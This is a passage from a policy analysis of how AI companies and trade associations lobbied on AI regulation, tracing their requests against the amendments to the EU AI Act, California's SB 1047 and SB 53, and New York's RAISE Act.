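Research on other federal rules is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite studies by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies discuss comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court.

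### Draft language, associations and experts

A lobbyist who offers draft language saves a legislator's staff some work. Anthropic's leaked bill was a complete text, but a company may ask only for a different definition or a single exemption. If the proposed wording becomes public, anyone can compare it with the final rule, but disclosure often takes a leak or a freedom-of-information request.

Trade associations make it harder to tell who wanted what. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that the associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Other experts thought that large companies had more control over an association's decisions than its smaller members. One researcher called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence" because governments often defer to it. A company can therefore welcome regulation in public while its association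 opposes the bill. Members usually discuss the association's public letter in private. Associations may also do legal work for their members. Tran and colleagues found that associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses.

Companies hire former officials partly for their contacts. One of Wei's experts recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums in 2023. This is weak evidence that the hire helped Microsoft get access, because the guests included its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates, whom Schumer might well have invited anyway.

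Former officials also run some of the lobbying firms that companies hire. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* describes a retired Virginia congressman and a former Google lawyer as leaders of successful new firms. Wei's experts disagreed about whether such moves were already a serious problem in AI policy. One expected the moves to increase once regulations existed, because companies would want help interpreting the rules from the people who had written them.

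Funding research is a slower way to influence policy. Companies pay for university labs, and academics who study large models often depend on companies for computing power. The former staffer pointed out that a company can support researchers who already agree with it, so it does not have to change anyone's mind. Philanthropists can do this too. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Coefficient Giving had helped pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. But the same staffer thought that technical expertise in Congress sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely, so a donor who wants strict rules might not get them by funding fellows.

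### What lobbying disclosures show

Federal lobbyists must report their clients, issues, and income or spending every quarter. *Generative Influence*, a study for Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), counted 3,570 people who reported lobbying on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The number of clients rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000 in the same period. An analysis by the campaign-finance researchers at OpenSecrets, republished by Truthout as *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, gives 774 organizations for 2025. A narrower definition of AI lobbying probably explains some of the difference.

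Corporations and their trade associations accounted for 82% of the lobbyist-client pairings that Tanglis and O'Grady counted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. But most of the clients, including Walmart and the American Hospital Association, were not AI developers, and their lobbyists usually worked on other subjects as well. These counts therefore give little idea of how many people lobbied on catastrophic risk.

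Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). It spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The next table gives totals for four other developers. The 2025 figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Raw Story, and Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The 2026 figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report.

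| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $13.1 million or $16.6 million | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million | $2.2 million |

The lower figure for Alphabet comes from Bloomberg and the higher one from the advocacy group Issue One, so totals from different trackers are not always comparable. Spending by the two younger companies has clearly grown, though. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic had overtaken Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Together the three companies spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending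 on Lobbyists* (2026). Groups that campaign on AI governance typically spend a few hundred thousand dollars a year or less.

These sums cover every subject on which a company lobbied. The forms do not require a company to state which side of a bill it took or how much it spent on that bill. Some of Anthropic's spending, for instance, may have gone toward its early 2026 dispute over the US military's use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. This estimate may include fees for other issues listed on the same form, and it leaves out lobbyists whom companies employ directly.

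Some influence never appears in federal lobbying data. TurbineOne, an AI defense company, gets advice on its messaging from Forbes Tate Partners, one of the firms that earn most from AI lobbying. Forbes Tate has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so neither has to disclose the fees. Separate state rules cover lobbying in state capitals. The federal totals also exclude research grants, election spending and gifts such as company donations to President Trump's White House ballroom. Axios suggested that, under Trump, election spending and gifts might achieve more than ordinary lobbying.

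### What companies asked of the EU AI Act

In Europe it is easier to compare companies' requests with what they got, because the AI Act went through several public drafts between 2021 and 2024. Industry had plenty of access to the officials involved. One of Wei and colleagues' experts cited a finding that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered AI meetings in 2023 were with industry.

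The Commission's first draft reserved its heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In 2022, legislators considered extending those duties to general-purpose systems, which customers could use for the same tasks. In a paper it sent to officials that September, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. It also opposed an amendment that would have covered systems producing text or images that people might mistake for human work. *Time* magazine obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and reported on it in June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for licensing.

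As OpenAI had asked, the European Parliament's version of that month left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. But it gave the developers of those models, including OpenAI, a separate set of duties.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on the models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. France had a promising developer of its own, Mistral, which former digital minister Cédric O had co-founded. Two of Wei's experts independently said that O had lobbied for a provision to exempt the company. Another described industry attempts to widen the open-source exemption and raise the compute threshold.

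The three governments lost the main argument, as the final Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones where a model presents systemic risk. However, it excuses open-source models without systemic risk from some of the paperwork, and its systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations was well above anything Mistral had released at the time. Mistral's lobbying may have helped secure these concessions, but the French government had its own reasons to protect a national company, and organizations such as Creative Commons had also asked for protection for open-source developers.

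The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. Developers do not have to sign the code, but following it is a recognized way to show they comply with the Act. Early drafts required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, and the third draft, in March 2025, made this optional. The change suited developers, but there was also a legal argument for it, because the Act ties systemic risk to the most capable models and a model does not have to be very capable to discriminate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the final code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

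Dozens of European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the Commission that July to pause the Act for two years. The Commission said it would not. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which were due in August 2026, to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The proposal kept the duties on general-purpose models, which had already begun. The late standards could have led the Commission to propose the delay even without the companies' letter.

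### What would prove capture

In 2013, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter set out a standard for claims of regulatory capture. As Tran and colleagues summarize him, a rule that matches one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. Someone alleging capture must first say what the public interest required, then show that the rule moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry sought this change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

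OpenAI's paper on the AI Act meets part of this standard. It proves that the company asked for the exclusion before legislators decided, but not that the request changed their decision, since other companies also opposed a broad high-risk category. The public may not have lost anything, because duties written specifically for general-purpose models may control their risks better than rules designed for hiring software.

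Better evidence would be an official's note giving the company's request as the reason for a change, or unusual wording that appears first in a company's paper and then in the law. A comparison could also help if it showed that legislators made concessions where a company lobbied and refused similar ones where it did not.

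## California's SB 1047: how a bill was amended and vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The legislature amended it ten times before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill from those months, and committee staff, companies and trade associations explained in writing what they wanted to change. Their requests can therefore be compared with the changes made to the bill, which usually requires leaked documents.

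### What the first version required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), or SB 1047, initially covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any other model likely to perform about as well. The largest models at the time were thought to have used about a tenth as many operations.

Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made certain harms much easier to cause, including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes the model committed on its own.

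A developer that made this determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury, and then escaped most of the other duties. A developer that could not make it had to:

- secure the model against theft and misuse
- be able to shut the model down promptly
- write and follow a safety protocol that named specific tests and passing results
- certify its compliance every year
- refrain from training or releasing the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained

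The bill also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance, review the certifications and charge fees to cover its costs. The attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and up to 30% for later violations.

The bill would also have required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, if the company's cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at its theoretical top speed. Developers and cloud companies would have had to publish uniform prices. The state would also have planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups.

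### The two coalitions

In California, an advocacy group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. Two of SB 1047's three co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice (now Encode), were mainly worried about catastrophic risk. The third, Economic Security California Action, was more concerned with market power. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both cloud computing and large models and could favor some customers over others. The bill included rules on pricing because of this concern.

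The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed about 40 supporters in its analysis for an April hearing. Most were small AI companies and safety research groups, but they included a council of iron workers' unions. The California branch of the Service Employees International Union had joined them by June. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed the bill, as did SAG-AFTRA, many individual actors and, in late August, Elon Musk. However, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it.

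The same analysis listed nine opponents, all of them associations. By the time the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) took up the bill in June, the list had grown to 19, including groups for fuel retailers, land title insurers and suppliers of road barricades. No frontier developer appeared on either side of the June list. Most of the new opponents would never train a large model, so the longer list is better evidence of how widely the California Chamber of Commerce could recruit than of how many companies the bill would bind.

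Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July about its public comments on the bill. In its reply, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called his intentions laudable but predicted that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership in technology. Google and Meta also opposed the bill.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The company argued that federal agencies had the expertise to manage risks from biological and nuclear weapons, which it considered a matter of national security, and that state offices would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. It also argued that differing state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China, and that a strict California law might drive engineers away. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow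 innovation* (2024), Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. He was nearly right, although OpenAI did object to giving the attorney general and a state board power over these risks. It did not call any of the duties unworkable or propose different wording. The Senate committee's staff had already quoted Sam Altman's 2023 testimony in favor of testing before release as evidence that the duties were reasonable.

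Some of the industry's most useful allies against the bill were Democrats in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. Eight days later, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its current form. Nancy Pelosi did not sign their letter, but she issued her own statement against the bill the next day. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, cited both Lofgren and Pelosi in its own letter, and so could present its objection as one that the city's best-known Democrat shared.

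### How the text changed

In April, Wiener defended the bill by saying that it applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, although the bill contained no such figure at the time. By early June, it had been amended to cover only models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. The committee analyses do not attribute this change to any one group, but it addressed the complaint that the bill would burden startups. The amendments also removed the clause on models with similar performance.

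As computing gets cheaper, a threshold based only on the number of operations would eventually cover ordinary models. The cost threshold prevented this, but if the price of computing halved, a model trained with 10^26 operations might cost only $50 million and fall outside the law, even if it was just as dangerous as before. The Assembly committee recognized this problem and noted that only the legislature could then lower the threshold.

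Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, was harder to deal with. Legislators had to decide who was responsible when one company changed another's model. The early June text shifted responsibility to the second company if it used more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original model. The Assembly committee replaced this with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety up to that point. Its staff estimated from leaked figures that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of that amount, could start to change a model's behavior.

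In August legislators added a minimum fine-tuning cost of $10 million. Anthropic had asked in July for $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The minimum protected small companies that adapt other people's models, but it was poorly drafted. Under a literal reading of the final text, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million met neither the definition of a new model nor that of a derivative of the original.

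In June the Assembly committee amended the bill to give the Frontier Model Division power to license auditors and adjust the compute threshold, and placed it under a five-member board to keep it fair. Anthropic wanted the division removed, arguing that an inexperienced agency with a vague mandate might harm startups as well as large developers. The final bill removed the division but enlarged the board to nine members, and gave the Government Operations Agency the power to set binding rules for audits. Board members could not have a financial interest in a company they regulated.

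The amendments also removed the reference to perjury. Trade associations had complained about potential criminal liability, and Anthropic had asked legislators to remove it. The final bill instead required a senior officer to sign an ordinary statement of compliance.

The change to the attorney general's powers was more complicated than either side's summaries suggest. The February version let the attorney general seek a penalty for any violation, but a court could issue an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), allowed fines for unsafe conduct only after harm or when a threat was imminent, and removed that condition from injunctions. The limit on fines still protected developers from large penalties over paperwork. For the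 cheapest model the bill covered, a first penalty could reach $10 million and a later one $30 million.

Finally, the standard of conduct became easier to meet. The bill first required developers to "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, then to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks, and in its final version to take "reasonable care". The last change shifted the test from the result to the developer's conduct, so a company that tested its model thoroughly and still missed a danger would have had a good defense. California law already makes people liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The bill would have applied a similar duty before anyone was hurt, and specified what courts should consider when judging whether a developer had met it.

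Some amendments made the bill stricter. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained of a "catch-22" in the exemption for models determined to be safe, because a developer had to test a model before training it to show that it was safe to train. The Senate committee's staff disagreed, saying that a developer only had to decide whether it could determine that the model was safe, and could proceed with safeguards if it could not. The Assembly committee's staff, reviewing a later version, agreed with the Chamber and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol and assess the model's risks. The same committee also made outside audits compulsory and changed a duty to "refrain" from releasing an unreasonably dangerous model into a plain prohibition.

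### What Anthropic asked for

In a 23 July letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill if legislators accepted all its amendments, and might support it if they accepted only some. The most important amendment was a shift from enforcing standards in advance to what Anthropic called deterrence. Each developer would decide what went into its safety protocol and publish it. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

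Anthropic cited its own experience to argue that the science was too immature for detailed rules. Its executives had spent months writing the company's safety policy, and the first attempt to apply it to a product had exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a state agency would probably do worse and might lock the industry into bad practices. The company also answered the objection that nobody sues a laptop maker when a terrorist uses a laptop. It said that developers can train a model to recognize and refuse dangerous requests, which a laptop cannot do.

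Deterrence works least well against the worst outcomes. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so if $50 billion in damage would bankrupt it, the prospect of $500 billion would hardly frighten its shareholders more. Compensation also does little for people who have been killed. Anthropic partly accepted these limits by leaving the state free to act against imminent catastrophic risks, but officials might have very little time by then.

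| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or false protocols and imminent catastrophe | Partly: limits on penalties, but injunctions remained |
| Count the quality of a protocol when judging "reasonable care" | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though another agency took some of its powers |
| Remove perjury | Yes |
| Cover a fine-tuned model only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost | Partly: $10 million, without the percentage |
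| Drop the rules on uniform pricing | Yes |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No, 72 hours |
| Exclude contractors from whistleblower protection | No |
| Remove the catch-all category of comparable harms | No |

In a second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged the new text to be about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal, which fits the table. Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. He said companies like Anthropic could feasibly comply. He still worried that vague audit rules or an overeager attorney general could bring back enforcement before any harm had occurred. He disagreed with the letter OpenAI sent the same day on federal regulation, because he doubted that Congress would act in time. More than two years later, Congress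 had still not passed a frontier safety law.

This is much better evidence of influence than a company's general support for regulation, because the requests came first, several appeared in the bill within weeks, and Wiener, the bill's author, acknowledged them. Zeff (2024), *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, quotes him as accepting "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressing the core concerns of Anthropic and others. But not all the matching language began with Anthropic. The February bill already asked the Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions on whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of its peers. The final bill used the same three words in its test of reasonable care, and Anthropic helped move this idea to the center of the bill.

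The concessions also won over few opponents. Anthropic had predicted in July that removing inessential provisions could broaden support, and in August it blamed the bill's backers for realizing this too late. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity but left "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". OpenAI opposed the bill on 21 August, and the next day the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto, calling the requirements premature. These opponents objected to a state regulating frontier models in this way at all, so no change to a fine-tuning threshold could satisfy them. Economic Security California Action, meanwhile, had lost the pricing rules it had argued for.

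The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly approved the final bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. More senators voted no the second time even though amendments had removed the perjury penalty. The most likely reason is that organized opposition had barely begun in May, but roll calls do not record senators' reasons.

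### Jail, startups and the shutdown switch

Critics often claimed that developers could go to jail. This had some basis until August, when the bill's perjury provision was removed, since perjury is a felony in California. The Chamber of Commerce's phrase "potential criminal liability" was therefore accurate in June but would have been wrong by September. Perjury means deliberately swearing to something one knows is false, so a developer who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed it. The March version also protected good-faith mistakes that a developer reported promptly. No version made it a crime to build a model that someone else misused.

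The claim that the bill covered startups was mostly wrong, though less so at first. The February text excluded companies that built applications on other developers' models, but its clause on similar performance could eventually have covered a small company that found a much cheaper way to train a leading model. After the June amendments, the bill would have covered a startup only if it spent more than $100 million on computing for one model. After the August amendments, it would also have covered a startup that spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning an existing covered model. Very few startups can afford either amount.

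Investors had a better argument about an indirect risk, that developers who feared liability would share fewer models with startups. The bill's text does not show whether this would have happened, or whether companies would have left California, as Lofgren warned. The final bill defined a developer by the training it did, not by the location of its headquarters, so moving to Texas would not obviously have helped a company that still wanted Californian customers. Withholding a model from California would have been a more effective way to avoid the bill's requirements, but far more expensive.

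The critics' most justified complaint was about the shutdown switch. The February version of the bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping all copies and derivatives of a model on every computer within the custody or control of "a person", though the drafters may have meant the developer. The Senate committee's staff described the requirement as a "kill switch" covering all copies and derivative models. On that reading, developers of open models could not have complied, because they do not control the copies that others download. An amendment before the June hearing was meant to fix this by exempting models shared under certain kinds of license, but the Chamber reasonably called its wording hard to interpret.

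The Assembly committee then limited the shutdown duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, and the final text did the same for the original model. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) correctly described the duty as applying to models that companies "directly control". By September, the claim that downloaded models would need a shutdown switch was therefore wrong. But a developer of an open model would still have had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause a catastrophe, and it could not have recall them if it later found a problem. The bill would therefore have made open releases riskier for the largest open developers, especially Meta.

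### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill. It regulated models by cost and size, and might give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. It did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. And it was not based on enough evidence about where AI was heading, so it might not keep pace with the technology.

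Newsom was right that the bill ignored small models. It let the Government Operations Agency update the compute threshold every year, which partly answered his concern about keeping pace with the technology. But the agency could not change the $100 million minimum training cost, so no update could have covered a cheap model designed for biology. This objection supports a broader law, which makes it an odd reason to veto this one. A law that covers some dangerous models may well be better than none, unless it makes people less careful, and Newsom offered no evidence that it would.

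The strength of his second reason depends on which harms the bill was meant to prevent. Regulating uses makes sense for hiring or lending, where a particular decision causes the harm. It is less suited to a model that helps a terrorist make a weapon, because the terrorist will ignore restrictions on use. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a government cannot let companies develop unsafe systems and then control them by restricting their use. Newsom's complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" was true in the sense that its duties applied however a model was used. But the bill prohibited a release only if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

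The third reason concerned timing. KQED quoted Wiener as replying that people were already trying to attack power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether large models would make this easier. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe. They disagreed about how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts, and neither had much direct evidence to cite because hardly any model had yet reached the bill's threshold.

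### Other explanations of the veto

Industry pressure is the obvious alternative explanation for the veto. Newsom began his message by pointing out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Several of them had asked him not to sign the bill. His main criticism resembled one that the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made in April, when it wrote that equating size with risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow. But he rejected the central argument in OpenAI's letter, writing that California did have a role in regulating risks to national security and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". If he was simply doing what the industry wanted, he passed up the argument that would have helped it most in later years. The Chamber's criticism was also common enough that he could have heard it from academics or his own staff.

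Newsom may have been responding to his party. Pelosi, a former House speaker and fellow San Francisco Democrat, made it politically easier for him to veto a bill that most Democratic legislators had supported. OpenAI called the House Democrats' request for a veto a rare step. Newsom mentioned neither that request nor Pelosi's statement in his veto message, and his actions are consistent with either agreeing with Pelosi or being afraid to cross her.

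Newsom may instead have wanted a safety law that he had shaped. He convened a group of experts on frontier models in the month of the veto, according to a later California State Senate press release. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which undermines the idea that he opposed all such regulation. His signature also raises doubts about his first objection, because SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. One could consistently accept a crude threshold for a duty to publish documents but reject it for a duty that exposes companies to injunctions and liability. Newsom did not draw that distinction in 2024, but Anthropic drew a similar one in 2025, when it praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. That description of SB 1047 was harsher than Anthropic's August 2024 letter, which welcomed the freedom the amended bill gave companies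 to write their own protocols.

These explanations are compatible, and the public documents cannot show how much weight each deserves. The Hill reported weeks of doubt about what Newsom would do, which suggests that he was either undecided or hid his decision well. Staff memos, early drafts of his veto message and a list of his private meetings would be more informative than any of the letters. Legislators made the largest concessions in August, after the opposition had organized, so nobody can know whether the amended bill would have met less resistance in April.

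## How narrower state laws passed in California and New York

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, Scott Wiener's second frontier AI bill. It required large developers to publish how they managed catastrophic risk and to follow what they published. It did not ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, require a shutdown switch or tie penalties to harm.

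Giving up the stricter duties gained Wiener no votes. The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16 and SB 53 by 45 to 7, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). The Senate's final vote was 30 to 9 on SB 1047 and 29 to 8 on SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bigger changes were outside the legislature. The Assembly privacy committee's list of opponents shrank from 19 organizations to nine, a frontier developer endorsed SB 53, and the governor's advisers had supplied much of the bill's reasoning.

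### The governor's experts

After the veto, Newsom asked for a report on frontier models from a group led by Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025. It recommended public disclosure of risks and safeguards, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. It also pointed to the tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about cancer. AI developers know the most about their own models, the report argued, so the state should make them share what they know.

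The report endorsed no bill, but it helped both Newsom and Wiener. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* noted that his experts now found that evidence of weapons and loss-of-control risks had grown since their March draft. Because Wiener revised SB 53 to "more closely align" with the report (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*), a second veto would have meant rejecting the governor's own advisers.

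But Wiener followed only some of the experts' advice. They warned against using a company's size to decide whether the law covers it, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. SB 53 still applies its heaviest requirements only to companies with high revenue. A requirement for independent audits was added to the bill in July and removed by September.

### What the sponsors gave up

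The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns", most of them in amendments of 5 September. The main ones were:

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Optional; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Revenue line for the heaviest duties | $100 million | $500 million |
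| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Updating who the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

SB 53 also matches the four requests that legislators had refused Anthropic in 2024, such as 15 days to report an incident. Other companies and associations wanted some of the same terms, so the match does not prove that Anthropic secured them.

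SB 53 leaves out the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic proposed in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows fines for only four failings by a developer: not publishing a required document, making false statements about risk or compliance, not reporting an incident, and not following its own framework. Only the attorney general can seek these fines. The law doesn't change existing legal remedies, so an injured person could still sue for negligence and might cite the company's framework as evidence.

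The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its risk thresholds, decides whether to release a model, protects its models from theft and controls the models it uses internally. The developer decides what the framework says on each subject and can change it later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold faces much lighter requirements. Its report on each new model only has to give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company.

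The law is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect because it drops the $100 million cost test. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is covered even if falling computing prices bring its training cost below that amount.

### Who moved, and how far

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments. It said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed. Without a law, it said, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. Dario Amodei also approved of treating small companies differently, telling KQED, "We don’t want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition". Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and later advised the Trump White House, praised the new bill's "respect for technical reality", according to AiNews.

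The committee's lists of supporters and opponents do not include OpenAI, Meta or Google, but Industry Insider counts Meta and OpenAI among the bill's most vocal opponents. OpenAI's known request makes that description plausible. In August its global affairs chief, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and already had a federal agreement. The letter did not name SB 53, but its proposal would have left OpenAI with little more to do to comply with state rules.

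OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted. California's emergency services office may accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The exception covers only incident reports, and the EU code does not qualify. Neither OpenAI nor Meta had campaigned for the law, but after the signing OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government", and Meta called the law "a positive step".

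The trade associations opposed the bill for longer than the companies did. The Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of these companies, asked Newsom to veto it. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the law had some thoughtful provisions for startups but objected that it still regulated how companies develop models.

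In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association made the surprising argument that SB 53 "should focus on model risk, not developer size", and that leaving out small developers of powerful models was a mistake. They could quote Newsom's experts in support, and they had said much the same about SB 1047. Large firms trying to burden smaller rivals would be expected to make the same request, but the associations also asked for changes that would have lightened the law for large developers: 60 days to correct violations, more flexible reporting deadlines and stronger protection for trade secrets. Legislators had meanwhile raised the revenue threshold in response to opponents, which gave the three associations further grounds for objecting.

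### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was final, and that version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. New York governors often make such agreements, and the legislature passes the amendments in its next session. The amending bill, S.8828, rewrote the act to follow the model of SB 53.

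| Clause | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in December 2025, with the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Who is covered | Developers spending over $100 million on computing; also some cheaper models | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
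| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Size of catastrophe | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50, or more than $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Not a separate category | Included |

The cheaper models in the June version were distilled models, which a developer trains on the output of a larger model. CSIS thinks legislators added them because of DeepSeek and removed them because another technique might produce models just as small and dangerous. But the possibility of another technique would be a reason to widen the clause, and the amendments narrowed it.

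The most important change was the removal of the ban on dangerous releases. Under the June text, the state could have penalized a company for releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if the company had followed its own safety protocol. Under the amended law, following the protocol is generally enough. But the lower casualty figure and the new category bring more risks within the law, and New York kept its 72-hour deadline instead of adopting California's 15 days. FPF notes that the law also requires large developers to file ownership information with the state and lets officials write further rules.

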